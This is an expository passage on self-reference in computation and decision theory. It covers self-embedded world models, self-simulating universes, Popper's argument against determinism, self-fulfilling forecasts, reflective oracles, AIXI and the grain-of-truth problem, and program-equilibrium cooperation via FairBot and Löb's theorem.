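John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, applies a similar idea to an agent's beliefs about the world. In *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, he argues that when a model describes a world that contains the model itself, the hard part is getting answers from it, not writing it down.

Wentworth starts from *lazy* data structures, which programmers use to represent infinite sequences in finite space. For example, we can define the list of whole numbers from *n* onwards as "*n*, followed by the list from *n* + 1 onwards". Writing out the whole list would take forever, but a lazy program stores the definition and computes a number only when another part of the program uses it, so it can find the third number in three steps.

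The world in Wentworth's example consists of a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer with a tape for memory and a head that reads and writes on it) and surroundings that supply its input. At every step, the machine receives input bits and random bits and produces output bits. A short list of equations describes how each part of this world depends on the parts at the previous step. For instance, a square of the tape stays the same unless the head is there to change it. The list is finite even though it covers infinitely many steps, so we can store it on the machine's own tape at the start. The stored description must include the tape's initial contents, and therefore itself, so we use a quine to write it.

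The machine can then calculate the probability that, say, its 50th output will be a 1. It traces the 50th output back to the parts it depends on, then to the parts those depend on, and so on to the starting state. This takes time but involves no infinite regress, because each step depends only on earlier steps.

Wentworth then tries to produce a paradox. The machine has two output bits, which are 00 while it is calculating, then 10 for an answer of zero or 11 for an answer of one. We program it to find the first output that isn't 00, work out which answer is *less* likely to appear there, and give that answer. It seems that the machine's output must contradict its own prediction.

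But the machine may never finish the calculation, in which case its output is 00 forever and there is no "first output that isn't 00". The question then has no answer. Even an observer outside the world with unlimited computing power couldn't find one, because the question is about a moment that never comes. Wentworth concludes that the trouble comes from the question and not from the model. (He also mentions that a different kind of machine could choose its answer at random, with equal chances, and consistently predict that it will.)

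A question about a definite time works differently. Suppose the machine tries to calculate its 1,000th output and is set to produce the opposite if it finishes in time. Any prediction it finished in time would then be wrong, so a correct method must take more than 1,000 steps, and the 1,000th output is 00. An outside observer can find this answer by watching the machine for 1,000 steps, and the machine can find it too, but too late to act on it.

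Wentworth notes that some well-defined questions would take an agent longer to answer than it has to make its decision, and a late answer may be as useless as none. He proposes finding out which questions an agent needs to answer and looking for methods that answer those quickly. For example, an agent could store its observations and use them only when they become relevant, without updating all its beliefs after each one. This seems a sensible way to divide up the problem, although he doesn't claim to know which questions an agent needs to answer.

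### Could a universe simulate itself?

According to the simulation hypothesis, our universe is a computation running on somebody's computer. People usually assume that this computer is in another universe. In *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, the physicist David Wolpert (2024) asks whether it could be in ours, which would mean that the universe is simulating itself.

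*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer could simulate our universe, however powerful computers become, partly because people inside an accurate simulation would want to simulate their universe too, leading to an endless series of simulations. Wolpert considers a similar objection and adds another, that a computer able to simulate the whole universe, itself included, would seem to be more powerful than itself. He uses Kleene's theorem to show that neither objection proves self-simulation impossible.

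Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its environment, which includes the people using the computer. In his model, time is discrete and the universe is deterministic. His two main assumptions are that some program can calculate the state of the whole universe at any later step from its state at the start, and that the computer in this universe can run any program, with as much extra memory as it needs.

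By the first assumption, there is a program *p* that takes a program *v* and a starting state *w* of the environment, and calculates the state of the universe at a chosen step, such as step 1,000, if the computer starts out with *v*. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *e* that does the same calculation with its own text in place of *v*. When the computer runs *e* and reads in the state of its environment, it calculates the state of the universe at step 1,000, including its own state at that step.

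This is consistent with the running-time equation, because *e* only has to compute what it was doing at step 1,000, not simulate itself to the end. Wolpert gives an example that he regards as a mild form of cheating. The computer saves the starting state of the environment and then only counts until step 1,000. Its own state at that step is easy to describe, since it has only been counting. It then uses the saved data to calculate the state of the environment at step 1,000, and adds this to the description.

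In another version, the computer works without a break. It calculates the state of the universe at one moment, then the state at the moment it finished that calculation, and so on. Each description is complete and accurate but already out of date when the computer finishes it.

Wolpert proves that some delay is unavoidable. Suppose the computer had stopped by step 1,000 with its result in memory. The memory would then contain a description of the environment followed by a description of the memory itself. But a full copy of the memory's contents would fill the memory, leaving no room for the description of the environment. The containment objection is correct here because Wolpert requires the result to be written out in full.

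Wolpert's delay applies to descriptions written out in full, but a different notation would avoid it. Suppose the memory contains a description of the environment at step 1,000, followed by a mark that means "and the memory is as you see it here". Like the `%r` in a quine, the mark stands for something without spelling it out. If the environment is simple enough for the computer to predict in advance, the computer can write this down early and stop. Its memory then no longer changes, so it has correctly predicted its own state as well as the environment's, and the description of the whole universe is correct when step 1,000 arrives.

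Wolpert leaves open how much longer than 1,000 steps the computer needs to describe step 1,000, and how this delay depends on the laws of the universe or the size of the environment. He also shows that no program can determine, for every universe, whether that universe can simulate itself.

Wolpert also says that if the result applied to us, there would be an infinite regress of copies of each of us inside computers within computers. His proof doesn't establish this, because a calculation that takes finitely many steps can't contain infinitely many copies of anything. In his counting example, the simulated computer isn't simulating anybody at step 1,000.

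It is also unclear whether the result could apply to us. Wolpert says he is concerned only with what is logically possible and doesn't assume that our universe meets his conditions. His sketch of how part of our universe might meet them supposes a region with infinitely many accessible parts that the computer can use as memory. In a finite region the size objection would return, and a full description of every detail might not fit. In the version of his paper published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity*, *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), Wolpert writes that we "might be in a simulation" that we ourselves are running, where "might" is best read as a claim about logical possibility.

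### Popper's argument against determinism

The philosopher Karl Popper used the limits of self-prediction to argue against determinism. In two 1950 articles titled *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, he argued that no calculator can predict all of its own future states, even in a world that follows Newton's laws. According to Takács, Popper derived this from Gödel's work. The biologist John Maynard Smith found the argument reasonable when he reviewed Popper's later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books.

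The claim is correct if we take "all" literally and require each prediction to come before the event. A calculator passes through several states while making its first prediction, so it can't have predicted those states beforehand. Popper similarly wrote in 1957 that a predictor trying to predict its own results will get them only after the event. This is consistent with Wolpert's computer, which describes each moment correctly but too late.

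But a calculator can predict many of its own states. One that is about to stop permanently can predict every state it will be in after it stops. A second calculator that is fast enough and doesn't interfere could also predict everything the first one does. Popper's defenders can reply that the second calculator is part of the world too, and that it can't predict all of its own states. No number of calculators can together predict everything that all of them will do.

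The paradox of self-prediction is a good argument against what Popper called "scientific" determinism, the view that someone within the world could in principle predict any event as precisely as they liked. Takács concludes from the paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself, which is fair if the view includes a predictor who is part of the world being predicted.

Most people take determinism to mean that the present state of the world and the laws of nature allow only one future. The argument doesn't affect this view, which Popper called metaphysical determinism and rejected for other reasons. Svozil warns against confusing determinism with predictability. He points out that a computer made of moving bodies that collide according to Newton's laws would be deterministic, but no general method could predict whether its calculations will ever end. Svozil (2007) derives other limits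 on physical prediction in the same way, by showing that anyone who could make the prediction could also solve a problem that no program can solve.

The program *e* in the halting proof is also deterministic. Its text, its input and the tester inside it determine what it does, and anyone who has seen the tester's output knows what that is.

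## How can a prediction allow for its own effects?

The program in the halting proof defeats its tester by obtaining the tester's answer and doing the opposite. People can similarly make a forecast wrong by reacting to it. Suppose a radio station forecasts each morning what share of the drivers going into town will take the coast road. Drivers dislike traffic, so more of them go inland when the forecast is higher. If the station forecasts a share *p*, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.4, and a forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.6.

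In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a public forecast of this kind need not rely on luck to come true. The station has to find a forecast that is still right after drivers have reacted to it, which means solving *p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, so *p* = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533. If the station announces that 53.3% of drivers will take the coast road, that share do. The forecast is a fixed point of the drivers' reaction, just as Royce's limiting point is a fixed point of his map.

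This suggests a way around the simulation objection. A forecaster who follows the effects one at a time has to work out the reaction to the first forecast, then the reaction to each revised forecast. Starting from 0.8, the series runs 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55, 0.525, and approaches 0.533 without reaching it. Solving the equation gives the answer directly, even when the series never settles. If the actual share were 1 − *p*, a first forecast of 0.2 would lead to 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8, but a forecast of 0.5 would come true.

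Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a share *p* of a bank's customers will withdraw their savings, and the share who then do so is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Three forecasts would come true: 0, because nobody panics; 1, because everybody does; and 0.5. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer any of them, although its choice decides whether the bank survives.

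### When some forecast must come true

The 1954 arguments use a theorem of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer. For a single forecast between 0 and 1, we can see why it holds by drawing a graph in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A forecast comes true where the graph meets the diagonal rising from the bottom left corner. The graph can't be below the diagonal at the left edge or above it at the right edge, so if we can draw it without lifting the pen, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of quantities, such as the traffic on every road in a county, if each lies between fixed limits and the outcomes depend continuously on the forecasts.

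If the response to a forecast isn't continuous, there may be no forecast that comes true. Suppose the share of drivers on the coast road is 0.7 when the forecast is 0.5 or less, and 0.2 when the forecast is higher. The graph jumps over the diagonal, so no forecast comes true.

One objection to the 1954 proofs is that drivers and voters come in whole numbers, so their reactions are never continuous. The objection is correct but often matters little. With 1,000 drivers, a forecast of 533 leads to 533.5, which we might round up to 534, and a forecast of 534 leads to 533. No forecast is exactly right, but the best ones miss by only one driver. The jump from 0.7 to 0.2 is much more serious, because every forecast then misses by at least 200 drivers.

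Economies may not meet the conditions either. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of markets under uncertainty. Jordan found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Even where Brouwer's theorem applies, it shows only that a correct forecast exists, and the forecaster still has to know how people will react in order to find it.

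An agent that always does the opposite of a yes-or-no prediction is the extreme case of a jump. Announcing either answer makes it false, so there is no fixed point. Forecasting a probability can create one. If the agent acts with probability 1 − *p* when we forecast *p*, the forecast is correct when *p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* must be one half. But if the agent acts whenever *p* is at most one half and does nothing otherwise, the jump returns and every forecast is wrong.

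### Reflective oracles

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers a certain kind of question in a single step. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define one that answers questions about machines that may use the same oracle. It compares a probability with a number the questioner chooses, without giving the probability itself.

The machines are Turing machines with two extra abilities. They can flip a coin that has any fractional chance of landing heads, and they can query the oracle. A query consists of the description of a machine *M* and a fraction *p* between 0 and 1. It asks whether the probability that *M* outputs 1 is greater than *p*. In the basic definition, *M* must halt with probability 1 and output either 0 or 1. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it is *reflective* if it follows these rules for every query:

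| Probability that *M* outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle | The oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than *p* | Always 1 |
| Less than *p* | Always 0 |
| Exactly *p* | Either, or a random choice with any odds |

If a machine repeats a query, each answer is independent of the others, like a new flip of the same coin.

A contrary machine *M* obtains its own description by Kleene's theorem, queries a reflective oracle about whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability *a*, then *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*. If 1 − *a* were more than one half, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and *M* would never output 1. If it were less than one half, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and *M* would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so 1 − *a* is exactly one half.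 Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with 0 or 1 with equal probability, as Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016).

The odds depend on the query. If the contrary machine uses 0.8 instead of 0.5, then by the same reasoning it outputs 1 with probability 0.8, so the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.2.

Asking more often doesn't help the machine. Even if it made the query 1,001 times and output the opposite of the majority answer, fair-coin answers would still be consistent, because either majority would be equally likely. A machine can estimate the oracle's odds from a fixed number of answers, but it can't learn them exactly. A slight change in the odds therefore changes the machine's behaviour only slightly, so the jump that defeated the forecaster doesn't occur.

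Despite these restrictions, a machine can use the oracle to find another machine's output probability to any desired precision. Suppose the probability is 0.3. A query with *p* = 0.5 gets the answer 0, one with 0.25 gets 1, and one with 0.375 gets 0, so the probability is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each query halves the range, and ten queries reduce it to less than a thousandth. This procedure never runs the other machine, so there is no regress even if the other machine makes queries about the first.

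The definition also covers machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and never halts with probability 0.2. The oracle must answer 1 if *p* is below 0.3 and 0 if *p* is above 0.5. The rules leave the answer open for values in between. In effect, the oracle can divide the 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

### Three ways to deal with a contrary program

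Kleene's theorem and Gödel's work allow similar constructions, with different results. Without an oracle, a program that runs its own text in order to output something else never halts, because each copy must first run another copy. Gödel's sentence *G* is true exactly when a given theory can't prove it. Suppose everything the theory proves is true. If it proved *G*, then *G* would be false, so it doesn't prove *G*. That makes *G* true, so the theory doesn't prove the negation of *G* either. With neither provable, *G* is undecidable in the theory.

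| Setting | Contrary case | Result | What the setting gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's theorem | A program that runs its own text and changes the output | It never halts | An output from every program |
| Reflective oracle | A machine that queries the oracle about itself and reverses the answer | It outputs 0 or 1 at random | A definite answer to every query |
| Logic | A sentence that holds exactly when the theory can't prove it | The theory proves neither the sentence nor its negation | A proof or disproof of every sentence |

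For an agent that has to act, the oracle's solution is the most useful of the three. The contrary machine always finishes, and "1 with probability one half" is a correct forecast of its behaviour. But the forecast gives only the odds, not the output of a particular run.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

Consistent odds are easy to find for one contrary machine, but a reflective oracle needs them for infinitely many machines, which may all make queries about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues' proof starts with two infinite lists of numbers. The first gives, for each query, the probability that the oracle answers 1. The second gives, for each machine, the probability that it outputs 1. The numbers can start as anything, and two rules then correct them.

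1. If the second list gives *M* a probability greater than *p*, the first list must have 1 for the query about *M* and *p*. If the probability is less than *p*, it must have 0. If the two are equal, it may have any number from 0 to 1.
2. Each machine's number must agree with the machine's next step. If the step is to halt, the number is the output. If it is an ordinary step, the number is the one listed for the machine in its new state. If it is a coin flip, the number is the average for the two possible new states, weighted by the odds. A query works like a coin flip, with the odds taken from the first list.

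A pair of lists that already obeys both rules describes a reflective oracle, so the proof needs a fixed point of the corrections.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply, because the first rule jumps from 0 to 1 as the machine's probability passes *p*. But at *p* itself, the rule allows every number in between. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to rules like this, which may allow a range of outcomes for each point instead of one. If the ranges have no gaps and fit together without breaks, some point lies in its own range.

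In the coast road example, suppose drivers who hear a forecast of exactly 0.5 don't mind which road they take, so any share from 0.2 to 0.7 might take the coast road. A vertical line then fills the jump in the graph and crosses the diagonal, so a forecast of 0.5 can come true. The proof that a reflective oracle exists uses Ky Fan's version of Kakutani's theorem for infinitely many quantities, but it gives no method for finding such an oracle.

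### Players who predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues designed reflective oracles for game theory. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs and each tries to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. A halting-tester wouldn't solve this even if one existed, because it would work only for ordinary programs, not for players that use the tester.

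With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one query. We count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and build a machine that outputs 1 with probability

> (1 + expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails) / 2.

This is greater than one half exactly when heads is the better choice. The player queries whether it is greater than one half, and chooses heads if the answer is 1 and tails if the answer is 0.

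Suppose the second player chose heads with probability 0.6. The first player would then do better with heads and would always choose it. But then the second player would do better with tails and would always choose that, so its probability of heads couldn't be 0.6. The only consistent possibility is that both players choose heads with probability one half. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from an instruction in either program to be unpredictable. When the two choices are equally good, the oracle may give either answer, with any probability.

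This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads to it. They also prove a partial converse. For certain finite sets of queries, one can construct a game whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers, so any method for finding equilibria also finds those answers.

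### AIXI and the grain of truth

In matching pennies, each player starts out knowing how the other works. A learning agent usually doesn't, and has to begin with a range of hypotheses. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could generate, and no computer could run AIXI, so an environment that contains another AIXI isn't among its hypotheses. If two of them meet, each assigns the truth a probability of zero. No evidence can raise that probability, because Bayesian updating only multiplies it. The two agents therefore aren't guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

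Adding AIXI to the list doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that considers the longer list is a new agent. It is typically harder to compute than anything on that list, so the list doesn't include it either. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they initially give positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players with such beliefs learn to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if they know the game and repeat it forever. It is hard to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using.

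Leike and colleagues give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. They start with the set of strategies that cooperate until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these the opponent is using, the best response is also in the set. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

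Reflective oracles give a set that contains every computable environment and also the agents that consider the whole set. The construction has three steps.

1. The hypotheses are all the machines that can query one particular reflective oracle. Some of them may fail to halt, but the oracle fills in their missing probabilities, so each hypothesis makes a complete forecast.
2. The agent's overall forecast is an average of these, weighted by how probable the agent considers each hypothesis. A machine with the same oracle can compute this average, so the average is itself one of the hypotheses.
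3. The agent chooses its action with a query like the one in matching pennies. An ordinary program could estimate the value of two actions ever more precisely, but if the values were equal, it would never find out. The oracle gives an answer even then.

The agent is thus the same kind of machine as its hypotheses. An environment that contains other agents like itself is on its list of hypotheses, and the agent assigns that environment a positive probability.

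The second step uses Kleene's recursion theorem. In the version given by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, the machine that computes the average needs its own earlier forecasts. It gets its own description through the recursion theorem, then queries the oracle about the behaviour of the machine described, so it never has to run itself.

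A grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. The second wins only a third of the time and could win every time by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. But if an agent starts with a strong belief that any change of strategy will reduce its rewards to zero forever, it never experiments and so never finds out that the belief is false.

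Agents that explore more can avoid this trap. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing almost as well as possible against the others approaches 1.

### What a computer can approximate

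No program can calculate the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose a program could calculate, to within a third, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any given query. We could then build a contrary machine that runs this program, instead of consulting the oracle, on the query of whether the machine's own probability of outputting 1 is above one half. The machine outputs 0 if the result is above one half and 1 otherwise. Since it uses no randomness, its output is certain, so the oracle's answer must be certain too. An error of up to a third is too small to confuse 0 with 1, so the machine always outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. This is impossible, because the oracle's answer must match the machine's output. A reflective oracle can therefore exist only if machines can sample its answers but can't calculate their probabilities.

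A program can still approximate a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, much like the functions in Case's stronger theorem. The program's guesses at the oracle's odds get ever closer to the correct values, though nobody can tell how close they are. At stage *k*, the program guesses the odds for the first *k* queries, in multiples of 1/2^*k*, and checks the guesses by running the machines in those queries for *k* steps. If the results contradict the guesses, it tries others, and if none work at this stage, it goes back and changes an earlier guess. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program changes each guess only finitely many times.

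Reflective oracles answer questions about what machines output. But Leike and colleagues prove that no single method of using them solves the halting problem with every such oracle, because the random answers leave out too much information.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the 2016 construction from outputs of 0 and 1 to any finite number of symbols, with separate sets for actions and observations. They also prove that players with a suitable broad prior meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which the earlier paper had claimed without a full proof. When such players repeat a known, computable game forever, their behavior will, with probability 1, eventually come close to some approximate Nash equilibrium. For unknown games, they show that limit-computable strategies can achieve Thompson sampling's guarantees in every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that there are other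 players.

These results need to be reconciled with earlier impossibility proofs. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that if we change the payoffs of a game like matching pennies by small random amounts, rational players almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other. A rational player chooses at random only when two actions have exactly equal value, and a random change in the payoffs almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set of possibilities doesn't allow for arbitrary changes of this kind, and that the oracle can restore an exact tie by how it fills in the missing probabilities of machines that don't halt. The reply is mathematically sound, but it makes the result less plausible as an account of real players, whose beliefs are unlikely to be balanced so precisely.

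### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI chooses an action by working out the best plan for everything that might happen afterwards. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI, which instead uses a self-model to predict its own future actions from what it has done so far. The agent considers each action it could take now, assumes that it will then behave as the self-model predicts, and chooses the action with the best expected result.

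Their argument that Self-AIXI learns to act as well as AIXI assumes that the agent's own strategy is one of those its self-model considers, but they didn't give a set of strategies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it is true for the strategies computable with a reflective oracle. The argument also needs a condition on how the agent would behave in situations that its own strategy doesn't lead to, and nobody has shown that any combination of strategies and environments meets it.

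In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe agents whose hypotheses are about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions in the same way as everything else, and updates its beliefs about both together. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even if other agents are learning and changing at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition. These agents' hypotheses include every computable universe, and the agents favour those with short descriptions.

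Because an agent of this kind has beliefs about itself and others together, its own actions can be evidence about what others will do. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent initially expects some similarity. If two identical copies play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, since mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. In the standard theory, both copies defect because neither choice causes the other.

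Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is approximately the best given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. This guarantee is limited because an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes could be mistaken. The cooperative result also depends on evidential decision theory, a disputed principle according to which an agent should choose the action it would most like to learn it had chosen. Self-prediction lets an agent reason this way but doesn't show that the reasoning is correct.

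### More than one consistent oracle

The rules for reflective oracles often allow more than one answer. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs the oracle's answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the machine always outputs 1, so the answer makes itself true, like the newspaper's report on the bank. Always answering 0 is also consistent, and so is answering 0 or 1 with equal probability.

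The oracle has even more freedom with a machine that never halts, because it can assign the two outputs any probabilities that add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues use this freedom to show that any assignment of probabilities to sequences of symbols, however hard to compute, is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. So not all reflective oracles are limit-computable, though some are.

The outcome of a game can depend on which oracle the players use. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle leads both to keep left, and another leads both to keep right. If the drivers used different oracles, they would crash even though each correctly followed a consistent set of predictions.

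The theorems about games avoid this by assuming that everyone uses the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and find it hard to justify for players in the real world. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings. The surroundings don't have to use an oracle, as long as they are among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent doesn't need to coordinate with anyone. But the agent still relies on answers from the oracle that no program can calculate.

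## How do agents use their own source code in decisions?

An ordinary program has no reflective oracle, but it can use its own description to work out what would follow from each of its possible outputs. One reader who disputed Bensinger's footnote outlined such an agent, following Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The agent has a description of itself, which it gets by quining, and a program that describes the whole world. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if my program gives this output, the world program gives that result", then gives the output with the best result.

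Nothing in the world program needs to carry the label "agent". Suppose the agent's program, A, outputs 0 or 1, and the world program is this:

```
x := the result of calculation K
y := the result of calculation L
if x = 1 and y = 1, the value is 10
if x = 0 and y = 0, the value is 3
otherwise, the value is 0
```

K might describe the currents in one computer's chip, and L those in a second computer of a different make. The text of A appears in neither. But if the agent can prove that K and L each give the same result as A, it can also prove "if A outputs 1, the value is 10" and "if A outputs 0, the value is 3", so it outputs 1. It doesn't have to find out which of the two computers it is running on, and its designers don't have to tell it what a transistor is. The same reasoning works if L is a simulation that somebody runs in order to predict the agent. (In the full proposal, A also takes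 inputs, and the agent compares whole rules for turning inputs into outputs, so copies with different inputs can still coordinate.)

The commenter admitted that it is a serious difficulty that the designers have to state the agent's goal in terms of the world program. If they want paperclips, they need to know what a paperclip looks like at the most basic level of physics. Another reader asked whether the agent needs an exact description of itself, since people manage with a vague and partly false one. The commenter replied that a machine that could do the same would be welcome, but nobody knew how to express the idea mathematically. With an exact description, "gives the same result as A" is at least a precise statement that the agent can try to prove.

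### A game between programs

Most work on this kind of reasoning concerns a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which programs play on people's behalf. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed in episode *49* (2026) of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, uses payoffs in which each player can either add 3 to the other's score (cooperate) or add 1 to their own (defect).

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
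|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 4 |
| First player defects | First gets 4, second gets 0 | 1 each |

A player scores 1 point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own scores both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Now suppose each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code before choosing a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) calls a Nash equilibrium between the submitted programs a *program equilibrium*.

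In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz found a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. As Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium*, both submit the same program, which cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The program needs its own text to make this comparison. The 57-character Python program that prints True for its own text and False for any other is such a program, if we read True as "cooperate" and False as "defect". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that the rules of the game could instead supply each program with its own text without changing the results.

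Two copies of Tennenholtz's program get 3 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because Tennenholtz's program defects against it, so neither player has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz's program dates from 2004, but *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to works from 1984, 1988 and 1998.

The same threat can enforce unequal bargains. Suppose the players agree on two programs. If each program finds the agreed text in its opponent, the first always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time. The first player then averages 1.8 and the second averages 3.4. The first player still can't gain by switching programs, because the second program would then defect.

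Tennenholtz's program is fragile, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that it defects against a version of itself with a slightly different comment, which the computer ignores. It would also defect against "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in another order. People who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce identical texts. Looser checks of the text also have problems. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in about 2014 in which many entries looked for particular words in the opponent's program, and he thinks the winner included those words and defected anyway.

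### Why mutual simulation never finishes

A program could instead judge its opponent by the opponent's behavior. It would run the opponent's program, with its own text as the input, and copy the resulting move. This works well against a program that always cooperates or always defects. It also works if one player submits the copying program first and the other then chooses a reply, because the best reply is to cooperate.

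But two programs that both follow this rule never finish, for the same reason that a program that runs itself never finishes. Each must run the other to the end and also take some steps of its own, so each would have to take longer than the other. Each program already has the full source code of both, so more information wouldn't help.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that try to prove what an opponent will do instead of running it. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. FairBot needs its own source code to state what it is trying to prove, because the claim is about how the opponent responds to that code. If the axioms prove only true statements,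 FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It is much less clear what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so a proof would apparently have to describe a proof about a proof, and so on. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that one might expect both programs to defect, because no proof of limited length could contain the whole series. In fact both cooperate, thanks to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

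> If a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a theory that includes the standard axioms of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it also proves P, where "provable" means provable in that theory. A theory whose proofs are reliable therefore can't prove this conditional for any false P, even though the conditional is true.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

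1. Suppose the theory T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true".
2. Add the assumption "P is false" to T, and call the result T\*. By step 1, T\* proves that P isn't provable in T.
3. But P is provable in T exactly when T\* is inconsistent, because deriving a contradiction from "P is false" is a way of proving P. So T\* proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T\* must then be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

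Take two FairBots, perhaps written by different people in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. In the same way, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
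3. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Arithmetic can prove step 3, because the argument uses only logic and the texts of the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument avoids a regress because step 1 considers only what a FairBot would do if a proof existed, without tracing its search for one.

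A practical program can't search through infinitely many proofs, so Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that check every proof up to a certain length and then stop. Two such programs still cooperate if their length limits are high enough, even if those limits differ. They can also cooperate despite differences that would prevent Tennenholtz's program from cooperating, such as different programming languages and, to some extent, different axioms.

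The outcome depends on which claim the programs try to prove. If we swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot, we get a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The derivation never uses the payoffs, so it works equally well with the names of the moves swapped.

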